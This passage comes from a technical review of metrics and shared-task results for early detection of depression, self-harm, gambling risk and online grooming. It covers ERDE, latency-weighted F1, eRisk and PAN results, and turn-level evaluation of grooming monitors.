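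Trotzek and colleagues also considered a system that flags only the 18 depressed users with fewer than ten messages per chunk and ignores the other 34. Its ERDE5 is 10.61%, practically equal to the perfect system's, although it misses two thirds of the people at risk. A perfect system and one that never alerted differed by less than two and a half percentage points, so false alarms could easily cancel out the benefit of correct alerts. Only two of the 30 entries in the 2017 competition had a lower ERDE5 than a system that never alerted would have had, whereas 22 had a lower ERDE50 than such a system.

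Trotzek and colleagues proposed counting the share of a person's messages instead of their number. Their variant, ERDE%, keeps the same curve but replaces k with

100 × k ÷ (total number of messages by that user),

so that o becomes a percentage. With o = 20, the perfect system that alerts after one chunk has an error of 0.00%. An earlier variant by Loyola and colleagues had made the cost simply the proportion of messages read. Trotzek and colleagues objected that this cost starts to grow at once, so even the quickest correct alert costs something.

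The eRisk organisers rejected the percentage. Parapar and colleagues explain that nobody monitoring a live account knows how much the person will go on to write, and they think a score should not depend on knowing it. Burdisso and colleagues object to the chunks for the same reason. A researcher scoring finished recordings knows the total and can easily calculate the percentage, but its value can change after the monitor has acted. An alert at message 30 of a 60-message chat comes at 50%. If the same two people write another 240 messages, that alert comes at 10% and looks much earlier, although the monitor did nothing differently.

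The percentage also treats very different waits as equal. With o = 20, an alert at message 2 of a ten-message chat and an alert at message 400 of a 2,000-message grooming chat both receive a penalty of 0.5. A child could suffer a great deal of harm in 400 messages. But Trotzek and colleagues are right that a fixed count doesn't suit every conversation. A deadline of 50 messages is useless for a chat with an AI assistant that ends after ten turns.

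eRisk solved the practical problem in 2019 by releasing messages one at a time. The organisers still had other complaints about ERDE: its penalty rises to 1 too quickly, a perfect system does not reach an error of zero, and the resulting number is hard to interpret. They kept ERDE but added a second score.

### Latency-weighted F1

Sadeque and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*, proposed multiplying F1 by a factor for speed. A correct alert after k messages gets the penalty

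−1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p × (k − 1))),

which is 0 after the first message and approaches 1 as k grows. The parameter p controls how fast it rises. The rest of the calculation is short:

- speed = 1 − the median penalty
- latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

This score separates strategies that ERDE rates almost equally. Alerting on all 909 users immediately has a speed of 1 and an F1 of 0.20, so it scores 0.20. Never alerting scores 0. With eRisk's value of p, a monitor that alerts on exactly the right 102 users after eight messages scores 0.97.

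eRisk departs from the original proposal in one respect. Sadeque and colleagues took the median over all at-risk users, including those whom the system missed, whereas eRisk takes it over correct alerts only. Parapar and colleagues argue that a missed user never triggers an alert, so there is no delay to measure.

An invented example supports measuring median latency over correct alerts only. Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 100 at-risk users, each at message 3, and reads all 400 messages from each of the other 55 without alerting. The median latency is 3 over correct alerts but 400 over all at-risk users, and the 400 reflects only how much the missed users wrote. If the monitor caught ten more users at message 3, the median over all at-risk users would drop from 400 to 3, even though the monitor would be no faster. The median over correct alerts leaves out the misses, but F1 already accounts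 for them.

Speed means little by itself because it excludes missed cases. The COTECMAR-UTB entry has a perfect speed of 1.00, but its F1 is 0.02, so its final score is also 0.02.

Using a median can hide late alerts. If a monitor raises 51 correct alerts at message 1 and 49 at message 1,000, its speed score is still 1. ERDE averages the penalties, so those 49 late alerts would worsen its score. For a monitor meant to prevent assaults, the slower half of the cases may be the half that matters.

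### How much p decides

Sadeque and colleagues chose p so that the penalty is 0.5 at the median number of messages per user. To place that halfway point at message h, the formula is

p = ln 3 ÷ (h − 1).

eRisk uses p = 0.0078, a value obtained from its 2017 collection, and this puts h at about 142. Someone testing a monitor on chats of ten turns might prefer h = 5, which requires p = ln 3 ÷ 4 = 0.2747.

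| Alert at turn | Penalty, p = 0.0078 | Penalty, p = 0.2747 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 84% |
| 142 | 50% | 100% |

A monitor that alerts at the last turn of a ten-turn chat loses only 3.5% of its F1 with eRisk's value, so the score hardly differs from ordinary F1. The same monitor loses 84% with the other value.

The choice of p can also change which system ranks first. The 2025 entry with the highest F1, 0.85, came from the team HIT-SCIR and had a median latency of 8. An entry from Lotu-Ixa had an F1 of 0.63 and a latency of 1. At eRisk's p = 0.0078, they score 0.82 and 0.63. At p = 0.2747, HIT-SCIR would fall to 0.22, while Lotu-Ixa would stay at 0.63 and rank first. The steeper curve would be a poor fit for Reddit histories that run to hundreds of posts, and eRisk's curve is an equally poor fit for a short chat.

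The unit of counting also matters. In 2025 the eRisk server released one whole discussion thread per round, and the threads of depressed users averaged 65 comments, counting those by all participants. If a latency of 8 means eight threads, a system may have seen around 520 comments before it alerted. Yet p still comes from the 2017 data, which contained only the users' own messages.

Latency-weighted F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies use the same p and count the same thing. Ideally, p would depend on how fast the harm approaches. Basing it on the median length of a history is convenient, but that length measures how much people write, which may be unrelated to when help would come too late.

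### Rankings at fixed checkpoints

Both scores evaluate a yes-or-no decision. In eRisk, each system must also give every user a risk score after each release. The organisers rank users by this score and evaluate the rankings after 1, 100, 500 and 1,000 messages (threads in 2025). The measures include P@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked users who are truly at risk, and NDCG@100, which covers the first 100 places and gives more credit for at-risk users near the top. An NDCG@100 of 1 means the order is the best possible.

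Parapar and colleagues have in mind an expert who inspects the top of the list. The number of people flagged then depends on how many cases the expert has time for, and a user who drops down the list after the next message is unaffected if the expert has not yet acted. The best 2025 system could pick out a few clear cases at once, filling its top ten correctly after a single thread, but it needed far more text to order the rest. Its NDCG@100 was 0.58 after one thread, 0.84 after 100 and 0.90 after 1,000.

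eRisk's checkpoints are too far apart to show much about early alerts. There are none between 1 and 100, and 49 of the 50 entries that made decisions in 2025 had a median latency between 1 and 25. A ranking also leaves out the decision about when to act, which is the hard part for a monitor without a human reviewer.

Some researchers place the checkpoints at percentages of each user's timeline instead. A recent example is the evaluation of *R-GCRED*, a system for estimating the risk of depression, on eRisk data. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen at-risk user higher than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.75 after 10% of the timeline and 0.90 after all of it. These figures show how the evidence accumulates, but the organisers' objection to ERDE% applies here too, since the full length of a timeline is unknown while a live system is reading it.

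### Recent uses of ERDE

Despite the criticism, researchers now use ERDE to build monitors as well as to compare them. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) bases the training of a language model on it. The usual training method needs a measure that changes smoothly, which ERDE does not, so the training minimises a related measure designed to fall along with ERDE. ERDE can also help select the best version of the model. Burdisso and colleagues had already tuned their classifier for ERDE50, and they report that other settings improved precision or recall but made ERDE worse. ERDE's penalty for false alarms began as a competition convention, but when developers tune monitors for ERDE, that penalty can determine how readily the monitors flag people.

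*Cogniscope* (2025) adapts ERDE to the detection of cognitive decline from activity on social media. It counts days instead of messages and replaces the S-shaped curve with

1 − e^(−d ÷ o),

where d is the day of detection. The cost now rises gradually from the first day, which removes the cliff. The system took 2.3 days on average to detect mild impairment and scored 0.022 with o = 100 and 0.011 with o = 200. An alert on day 2.3 would cost 0.023 and 0.011 under this formula, so the two scores do little more than restate the average delay, and doubling o halves the error without any change in the system. The formula also has no term for a false alarm on a healthy person. In that respect it is weaker than the original, where such an alarm is cheap but not free.

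### Premature alerts on true cases

All these scores count from the first message, whatever it contains. In Losada and Crestani's collection, that is the oldest message they could retrieve. Some people mentioned their diagnosis the day after receiving it, while others had been diagnosed years earlier and wrote most of their messages after the diagnosis. An alert at message 1 counts as the earliest possible, but it may come late in the illness or before the person has written anything that points to depression.

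Other fields sometimes measure delay from when the problem begins. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a score for systems that look for faults in streams of measurements. An alarm within the first k steps of a fault counts as a detection, and if the alarm comes later, the whole fault counts as missed. An alarm before the fault should count as false because it falls outside the fault. To score conversations this way, someone has to mark the turn at which the evidence becomes sufficient, as Shen and colleagues do with the harm-enabling turn, because a label for the whole person doesn't identify that turn.

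With only that label, the penalty for false alarms on other people is all that discourages guessing, and under ERDE5 it is a weak deterrent. Suppose ten users open with the same two questions, and two of them turn out to be stalkers. With the 2025 false-alarm penalty of 0.112, alerting on all ten at turn 2 incurs 8 × 0.112 for the false alarms and 2 × 0.047 for the correct alerts, a total of 0.99. Waiting until turn 8 and alerting on only the two stalkers incurs 2 × 0.953 = 1.91, so ERDE5 favours guessing. ERDE50 favours waiting, with a penalty of 0.90 for guessing and practically zero for waiting. If the test data contain no benign users with that opening, guessing incurs practically no penalty under ERDE50 and a far smaller penalty than waiting under ERDE5.

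In the invented conversation, ERDE5 gives a penalty of 0.05 to a monitor that alerts on the stalker at turn 2, and 0.95 to one that waits for the request for the woman's address at turn 8. Latency-weighted F1 also penalises the earlier alert less, whatever the value of p. Neither score deducts anything for accusing the stalker before there was evidence.

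## What public competitions in early detection found

Since 2012, public competitions have tested systems that look for signs of grooming, depression, self-harm and addiction in people's messages. The teams in each competition work on the same data, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate studies.

### Predators in chat logs

The first of these competitions did not measure timing. It was held in 2012 as part of PAN, a yearly series of shared tasks on text analysis. Sixteen teams received a test set of 155,128 conversations among 218,702 users, 254 of whom were predators. The predators' chats came from Perverted Justice, a US group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. The benign chats were mostly discussions from public chat channels and conversations between strangers on the website Omegle, some of them sexual.

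The winning team, led by Esaú Villatoro-Tello, first discarded chats with only one participant or very few messages. One classifier then picked out suspicious conversations, and another separated the predator from the victim in each. The two people in a grooming chat discuss the same things, so a classifier that judges users in a single step can easily confuse them. The system flagged 204 users, 200 of whom were predators, and achieved a precision of 98% and a recall of 79%.

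The organisers ranked the teams by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The organizers expected police officers to use these systems and wanted them to spend their time on real suspects, so entries were scored by F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. The winner, with 98% precision and 79% recall, scored 0.93. A system with those two figures swapped would have the same F1 of 0.87 but an F0.5 of only 0.82. The winner missed 54 predators and wrongly flagged 4 people, while the other system would miss about 5 and wrongly flag about 67. The winner's balance suits an investigator looking for suspects, but the other might be better for a service that only shows a child a warning.

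Nobody can tell from these data how early either system could have acted. The organisers cut the chats wherever the participants paused for more than 25 minutes and limited each segment to 150 messages. They also removed the dates, so researchers cannot put one predator's segments back in order. The tenth message of a segment might be the tenth the predator ever sent that person, or the thousandth. Vogt and colleagues later replaced these segments with complete chats to study timing.

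### From chunks to single posts

eRisk made timing part of the task. The ten chunks of 2017 and 2018 gave a system only ten chances to act. Since the change to single posts in 2019, the server has waited for a decision about every user before sending the next item, and a team can revise its silence but not an alert.

The topics have changed from year to year. The table shows the make-up of the test data for some of the tasks. The gambling figures come from *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2022* (2025), and the 2022 depression figures come from *ELiRF-UPV at eRisk 2025* (Casamayor, Ahuir and colleagues, 2025).

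| Task | At-risk users | All users | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 2017 | 52 | 401 | 13% |
| Depression, 2018 | 79 | 820 | 10% |
| Self-harm, 2019 | 41 | 340 | 12% |
| Self-harm, 2020 | 104 | 423 | 25% |
| Self-harm, 2021 | 152 | 1,448 | 10% |
| Gambling, 2022 | 81 | 2,079 | 4% |
| Depression, 2022 | 98 | 1,400 | 7% |
| Depression, 2025 | 102 | 909 | 11% |

In the first self-harm task, in 2019, teams received no labelled training examples, and the best F1 was only about 0.5. In 2020, the 2019 test set served as training data, and a team called iLab got the best results with fine-tuned BERT-type language models. In 2021, UNSL, a team from the National University of San Luis in Argentina, had the leading entry.

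| Entry | Median latency in posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab 2020, quickest | 2 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| iLab 2020, best latency-weighted F1 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| iLab 2020, highest F1 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| UNSL 2021 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Waiting for ten posts instead of two greatly improved iLab's precision. Waiting for a hundred raised recall from 58% to 69% but did not improve precision further. Even so, the most accurate entry missed almost a third of the people who self-harmed. After two or three posts, both teams' alerts were wrong nearly half the time, even though a quarter of the users in the 2020 test set were at risk.

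### Depression in whole discussions

Until 2025, eRisk released only the target person's own posts. That year, it released whole threads, including everyone else's comments. Parapar and colleagues explain that a seemingly neutral remark may reveal hopelessness if it answers a plea for support. However, the teams had to train on data from earlier years, which lacked other people's comments.

Twelve teams submitted 50 runs, each of them one configuration of a system. The test set had 102 depressed users and 807 control users, the organisers' term for people without depression. These are some of the results:

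| Team | Median latency in threads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, highest F1 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| HIT-SCIR, a quicker run | 4 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ELiRF-UPV | 7 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| HU | 11 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| UET-Psyche-Warriors | 16 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| PJs-team | 17 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Lotu-Ixa | 1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| SINAI-UJA | 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
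| Capy-team | 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

HIT-SCIR, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, had a language model write comments on the old posts to make up for the missing replies. Its system compared each person's posts with symptom descriptions from psychological questionnaires, kept the closest matches, and based its decision on those. The run with the highest F1 alerted after eight threads and raised about 29 false alarms. Another run alerted after four threads and caught the same share of depressed users, with only about five more false alarms.

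The best run from the runner-up, ELiRF-UPV, used a much older technique, a standard classifier called a support vector machine, trained on how often short sequences of letters occur. That run had an F1 of 0.79, while the team's four runs with Longformer, a language model for long texts, scored between 0.46 and 0.67.

Commercial and open language models did reasonably well without any special training for the decision. *Transformer Ensembles and LLM-Powered Approaches for Depression Symptom Analysis* (Vachharajani, 2025) describes PJs-team's system, which first screened posts for pessimism, feelings of punishment, self-dislike and indecisiveness, then asked four models whether the person showed signs of depression. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.71, and the other three scored 0.63 to 0.65. Requiring three of the four to agree gave 0.67, lower than Claude alone. Newer models might well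 do better, since all four are now old.

At the other extreme, eight of the 50 runs, including all five from Capy-team, flagged nearly everyone and had an F1 of 0.20. Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel's system caught 97% of the depressed users, but only 17% of its alerts were correct. In *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025* (2025), they interpret its behaviour as a tendency toward overdiagnosis.

The five runs from another team, NYCUNLP, show how waiting affects errors. All five received identical scores for their rankings after one thread, which suggests that they share a model and differ mainly in how readily they alert. The number of false alarms in each run follows from its published precision and recall.

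| Median latency in threads | Precision | Recall | False alarms (approx.) | Depressed users missed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 630 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 530 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 470 | 5 |
| 13.5 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 440 | 6 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 380 | 7 |

The slowest run raised about 250 fewer false alarms but missed seven people who were depressed, and four in five of its alerts were still wrong. HIT-SCIR's quicker run raised only about 34 false alarms after four threads, so a better classifier helped far more than waiting for fifteen extra threads.

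### Results from 2026

eRisk repeated the task in 2026 with 523 users and 500 threads. Teams could now train on the 2025 test set, which contains whole discussions. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, lists the best run of each of the ten teams that processed all the threads. Six of them appear below, with NDCG@100, the measure of how well a system ranks users by risk, after 500 threads.

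| Team | Median latency in threads | Precision | F1 | NDCG@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUGETIME | 9 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| UNED-GELP | 4 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| INSA-Lyon | 13 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Lotu-ixa | 7 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| erisk-cedri | 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| DeepCare | 5 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The best F1 was about the same as in 2025, although the two years used different test users. The weaker teams improved much more. In 2025, six of the twelve teams had no run with an F1 above 0.40, while the lowest score among the ten teams in 2026 was 0.71. Part of this difference may come from selection, since 16 teams took part and the list leaves out those that did not finish.

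DeepCare was a cautious monitor. Only one in twenty of its alerts was wrong, and its median latency was five threads. But its precision and F1 imply a recall of about 57%, so it missed more than two in five depressed users.

Chiu also tested whether a monitor can learn when to stop reading. A small neural network receives the current probability of depression, its latest change, its highest value so far, the amount of text and the number of threads. The monitor alerts once the network's confidence has been high for three threads in a row, but never before the fifth thread. On the official test, a fixed threshold with the same three-thread rule had an F1 of 0.72 and a latency of 9 threads. The learned rule reduced latency by only one thread, to 8, and had a lower F1 of 0.69. Its ERDE50, the measure Chiu wanted to improve, was slightly better, at 0.07 instead of 0.08.

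### Interviews with simulated patients

In 2025, eRisk added a pilot task in which systems could ask questions, instead of only waiting for the next message as in the tasks described so far. The organisers set up twelve personas in ChatGPT, each with a life history, a level of depression and up to four main symptoms. Clinical psychologists interviewed draft versions and helped refine them. The competing systems talked to each persona and estimated its score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with 21 symptoms, each rated from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 63.

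The best entry came from SINAI-UJA at the University of Jaén. It averaged about 6.5 messages per conversation, and its estimates were off by four to five points on average. However, it named only 29% of the main symptoms correctly. The same team had flagged far too many people in the Reddit task, where it used a different kind of language model (Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2025, *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*).

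The official accuracy score can make large errors look small. It is one minus the average error divided by 63, so a score of 0.80 means an average error of 12.6 points, wider than the organisers' whole band for mild depression. An entry with a human interviewer scored 0.80, compared with 0.93 for SINAI-UJA.

In 2026, the task grew to 20 personas built on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and 21 teams completed it. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) reports that the winner used an average of six messages per conversation and scored 0.925, an error of about 4.7 points. Gong and Guecha's own system came second among the teams, using 11.5 messages with an error of 5.9 points. SINAI's system used 4.4 messages and had an error of 6.4 points. Longer interviews did not reliably produce better estimates.

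False alarms remained a problem. One persona had a true score of 6 (minimal depression), but two versions of Gong and Guecha's system rated it 28 and 20, both in the moderate range. The personas could also contradict themselves. When the system asked whether it had been harder on itself than usual, one persona said no in one session and yes in another.

To reduce such fluctuations, Gong and Guecha ran 10 to 20 interviews with each persona and submitted the three closest to the typical result. A real patient would not agree to repeat an interview 20 times. The official count of 11.5 messages also covers only one conversation, and 20 conversations would contain about 230. The personas may also be easier to assess than people who hide their distress, because the 2025 organisers instructed them to show their main symptoms repeatedly and consistently.

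### MentalRiskES

MentalRiskES has run similar competitions in Spanish since 2023, covering disorders such as depression, anxiety and gambling. Its 2025 task asked systems to separate people at high risk of a gambling disorder from those at low risk, so a system could not succeed just by recognising the topic. According to *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025), UNSL's entries took the top two places but still had difficulty telling the groups apart. MentalRiskES's *Results and Working Notes Submission* indicates that the 2026 edition covered the risk of addiction.

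### Early in the record

A low latency in these competitions means that a system read few posts, not necessarily that it detected an illness in its early stages. The depressed users in the 2025 test set averaged 398 threads over about 1,695 days. At an even pace, the first eight threads would cover roughly 34 days, but the illness may have begun long before the first thread.

The rankings support this reading. The ten depressed people HIT-SCIR ranked at the top after a single thread probably showed signs of depression from the start of the record, so finding them quickly is weak evidence of whether a monitor can notice someone becoming ill.

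To measure that, the organisers would need to mark the message where the signs begin. Casamayor and colleagues point out that these labels would also help with training, because a system could treat earlier messages as negative examples. Chiu says the system identified most depressed users within the first two percent of their history. That is true of their posts, but it doesn't show how long those users had been depressed.

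### Explicit talk about depression

The labels in these collections often depend on what people say about themselves. Losada and Crestani found the depressed users for the original collection by searching Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". If similar statements remain in the test data, a system can succeed by finding people who talk openly about their diagnosis. In the 2017 competition, Trotzek and colleagues gave their classifier separate features for phrases such as "my therapist" and for the names of antidepressants.

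Chiu's errors suggest that the scores still depend heavily on open talk about depression. Among 159 control users in a validation set, nine received very high scores because they wrote with empathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30, even after hundreds of threads. Chiu also tried keeping only the posts that resembled descriptions of symptoms, but this doubled the ERDE50 error from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter made empathetic users look more depressed and removed the less explicit posts in which some depressed users revealed their depression.

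These results are consistent with a leak but do not prove one, because depressed people may talk more about depression anyway. A direct test would be to remove every mention of a diagnosis, therapy or medication and measure how far the scores fall.

The amount of text is another possible leak. In Chiu's data, depressed users wrote about 2.6 times as much as control users at every stage, and the classifier received the word count as an input. In the 2022 gambling data, at-risk users had written less than the others, about 180 posts each compared with about 500. A monitor that learns from one collection to associate more text with risk could therefore fail on another.

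### Thresholds and rankings

A system may rank people well by risk and still alert at the wrong time. *Leveraging Conversational Context and Semantic Relabeling for Early Depression Detection* (Larrayoz, Casillas and Pérez, 2025) reports this for Lotu-Ixa. After 100 threads, the ten highest-ranked users in four of Lotu-Ixa's five runs were all depressed, but only 43% to 53% of the alerts in those runs were correct. Larrayoz and colleagues attribute the incorrect alerts to a threshold that was too low, which they could not adjust because the training data lacked whole discussions. Weaker teams improved in 2026, when such data were available, which fits this explanation.

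The opposite failure, good alerts with poor rankings, is also common. UET-Psyche-Warriors had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.73 in 2025, but at most three of the top ten users in its rankings after 100 threads were depressed. In 2026, Lotu-ixa had an F1 of 0.76 but an NDCG@100 of only 0.23 after 500 threads. Since alerts are final, some teams may have stopped updating the scores of users they had already flagged, which would spoil the later rankings without affecting the alerts.

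The idea that thresholds fail more often than rankings therefore holds mainly for the first thread. At that point, 24 of the 50 runs in 2025 had at least nine depressed users in their top ten, including seven runs whose final F1 was below 0.40. Even this comparison favours the rankings, because finding ten clear cases is much easier than deciding correctly about all 909 people.

### More positive cases than in live traffic

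HIT-SCIR's best run wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the control users, in data where 11% of all users were depressed. Gong and Guecha cite an estimate that depression affects over 280 million people worldwide, or about 3.5% of the population. If the system kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, about half of its alerts would be correct at a base rate of 3.5%. At 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

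PAN's 2012 data are an exception, because only 0.12% of the users were predators. The winning system's 98% precision is impressive when predators are that rare. But most of the benign chats looked nothing like grooming, and the system could read every segment before deciding.

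## Experiments on recorded grooming chats

Vogt and colleagues replaced PAN's short segments with complete chats to test how early a monitor can detect grooming. The chats come from the archive of Perverted Justice, which published its volunteers' conversations with convicted offenders.

### From small talk to approach

Luring communication theory, which Loreen Olson and colleagues published in 2007, describes how an adult draws a child into abuse. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses three phases from this theory. In the exchange of personal information, the adult builds trust through what looks like ordinary conversation. In the grooming phase, the adult introduces sexual topics. In the approach phase, the adult presses for physical contact, often at a meeting.

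The first phase is hard to detect because its content is ordinary. In *Protecting children online*, Tudini, Ey and colleagues (2025) studied 94 chats from the Perverted Justice archive and looked most closely at the ten with the longest non-sexual openings. The offenders asked about hobbies, school and what the other person was doing that day. But they dominated the conversation, asking 78% of the personal questions and introducing 77% of the new everyday topics. A monitor could count questions and new topics, but the study had no ordinary chats for comparison, and a classmate who is keen to make friends may also ask most of the questions.

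It is also hard to tell where the first phase ends. When one offender offered to drive over and go to the movies, Tudini and colleagues judged that the message could still pass as friendly. The phases also don't always follow in order. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, describe a process that advances and recedes with the offender's goals and the victim's responses.

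### A monitor with two tiers

ChatCoder2 is a collection of 497 complete Perverted Justice chats that India McGhee and colleagues assembled in 2011. In 155 of them, individual messages carry labels for the three phases. The collection has no normal chats, so Vogt and colleagues combined it with the normal segments from PAN's data and called the result PANC. Its test portion has three parts:

| Part | Number | Average length in messages |
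|---|---|---|
| Complete grooming chats | 199 | 2,248 |
| Segments cut from those chats | 1,426 | 65 |
| Normal segments | 11,733 | 36 |

Vogt and colleagues measured latency on the complete grooming chats. They had no complete normal chats, so they measured precision, recall and F1 on the segments instead.

Vogt and colleagues' monitor works in two tiers. In the first, the language model BERT classifies the latest 50 messages, or all of them if there are fewer, as suspicious or not. This window moves forward with each new message. The second tier counts the suspicious windows among the last ten and raises an alert when the count reaches a threshold, which they call "skepticism" and set to 5 in their main experiments.

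The second tier stops a single odd window from triggering an alert. But neighbouring full windows share 49 of their 50 messages, so five suspicious windows are far from independent evidence. The second tier mainly checks that the suspicion lasts for a few messages.

The researchers tested three versions of BERT, training each three times:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median latency in messages | Latency-weighted F1 |
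|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 54 | 0.67 |
| BERT-base | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 18 | 0.81 |
| MobileBERT | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44 | 0.58 |

BERT-large is the biggest model, but one of its three training runs went badly and lowered its average. MobileBERT is small enough to run easily on a phone, which matters for encrypted chats that no server can read.

Vogt and colleagues also tried every threshold from 1 to 10. As they raised it, precision went up, while recall and speed went down. For BERT-base and MobileBERT, latency-weighted F1 hardly changed between thresholds of 3 and 7, because the gain in accuracy roughly cancelled the penalty for delay. The score therefore doesn't help much in choosing among those settings, and the right choice depends on what happens after an alert.

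Vogt and colleagues set the penalty for delay by judgement. By convention, it reaches 0.5 at the median chat length, here 1,055 messages, which they considered far too late. They made it reach 0.5 at message 90 instead, because the two people in the median labelled chat had exchanged about 20 grooming messages by then. They would have preferred a separate setting for each chat because the chats varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 200 messages.

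A median latency of 18 messages is surprisingly low. In the 94 chats that Tudini and colleagues examined, the median chat turned sexual at message 67, and only six had done so by message 18. They had excluded twelve others, mostly for sexual openings or screen names, but even if all twelve turned sexual immediately, only 18 of 106 chats (17%) would have done so by message 18. The two studies may not cover the same chats, but they draw on the same archive. Something other than sexual talk probably triggered most of BERT-base's early alerts. The model may have picked up real signs of grooming in the small talk, or learned to recognise Perverted Justice chats.

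### Judging the turn of the alert

An and colleagues used the labelled messages to check whether alerts came at a sensible moment. They call a turn risky if it belongs to the grooming or approach phase. Chat-level scoring counts any alert in a grooming chat as correct, while turn-level scoring counts it as correct only if it falls on a risky turn and as a false positive otherwise.

They retrained the two-tier monitor with BERT-base and tested it on 69 labelled grooming chats and the 11,733 normal segments, which they treated as whole chats. Its F1, 0.89 in the original study, was now 0.36 under chat-level scoring and 0.09 under turn-level scoring. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out approximate counts behind each figure:

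| Test | True cases | Alerts scored as correct | Alerts on true cases scored as wrong | False alarms on normal chats | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by segment | 1,426 | 1,369 | 0 | 300 (2.6%) | 0.89 |
| New, by chat | 69 | 69 | 0 | 252 (2.1%) | 0.36 |
| New, by turn | 69 | 15 | 54 | 252 (2.1%) | 0.09 |

The first drop comes from the lower base rate. In the original test, 11% of the items were true cases because each long grooming chat supplied several segments, compared with only 0.6% in the new test. The monitor flagged a slightly smaller share of normal chats than before, but these false alarms now outnumbered correct alerts by more than three to one. With the same 96% recall and 300 false alarms but only 69 true cases, the original monitor's F1 would have been about 0.30.

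The second drop comes from timing. The monitor alerted in all 69 grooming chats, but only about 15 of those alerts fell on a risky turn. Its recall under turn-level scoring is still 100% because An and colleagues count a badly timed alert as a false positive, not a miss.

### Rewarding speed

An and colleagues then built a monitor of their own, using a method they call speed-control reinforcement learning. In the first stage of training, a language model called RoBERTa learns from the labels to recognise risky turns, reading each turn together with up to 50 earlier ones. In the second stage, the monitor practises on whole chats and receives a reward or a penalty at the end of each:

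- an alert on a risky turn earns the speed score, which is one minus the penalty for delay
- an alert on any other turn loses the same amount
- reading a normal chat to the end without an alert earns 1
- reading a grooming chat to the end without an alert loses 1

The penalty for delay reaches 0.5 once the chat contains 20 risky turns. If that happens at turn 90, an alert on a risky turn adds 0.82 to the score at turn 30 and 0.50 at turn 90, while an alert at turn 10, if that turn is harmless, subtracts 0.94. The earliest wrong alerts therefore lower the score the most, almost as much as missing a grooming chat altogether. ERDE, the error score from eRisk, instead penalizes all false alarms equally, regardless of when they occur.

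The second row of the next table shows the monitor after the first stage only. The counts again follow from precision and recall.

| Monitor | False alarms among 11,733 normal chats | Alerts on a risky turn, of 69 chats | Latency-weighted F1, by chat | Latency-weighted F1, by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier BERT-base | 252 | 15 | 0.244 | 0.062 |
| Turn labels only | 40 | 22 | 0.489 | 0.211 |
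| Turn labels and speed reward | 56 | 59 | 0.401 | 0.365 |

The full method does much better than the older monitor on both counts. But the turn labels account for the whole reduction in false alarms, and adding the speed reward raised them again, from about 40 to about 56. The reward did improve timing, raising the share of grooming chats with an alert on a risky turn from about a third to 86%. An and colleagues report that the reward more than doubled precision, but this is true only under turn-level scoring, and the monitor without the reward does better under chat-level scoring.

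The reward did not work without turn labels. When An and colleagues treated every turn of a grooming chat as risky, the monitor trained with the reward flagged nearly every normal chat, almost immediately. A flat reward of 1 for any correct alert, regardless of timing, also worked less well. Even with turn labels, it made the monitor alert sooner but lowered turn-level precision from 48% to 16%.

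The new monitor's alerts were better timed but came later, with a speed of 0.57 against 0.69 for the older monitor. If An and colleagues calculated these speeds with the same setting for each chat as in training, the older monitor's median alert came about 59% of the way to the twentieth risky turn, and the new monitor's came about 84% of the way. By then, a child may have received many risky messages.

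### Premature alerts or a few turns late

Turn-level scoring comes closer than chat-level scoring to catching premature alerts, but it uses only the label of the turn on which the alert falls. If an offender makes a sexual remark, the child replies "lol" and the monitor alerts on the reply, the alert counts as wrong even though the evidence has already appeared. This rule penalizes the two-tier monitor, which has to collect several suspicious windows and so will often alert a few messages after the suspicious remark. Nearly half of its alerts in grooming chats fell on turns that belong to none of the three phases.

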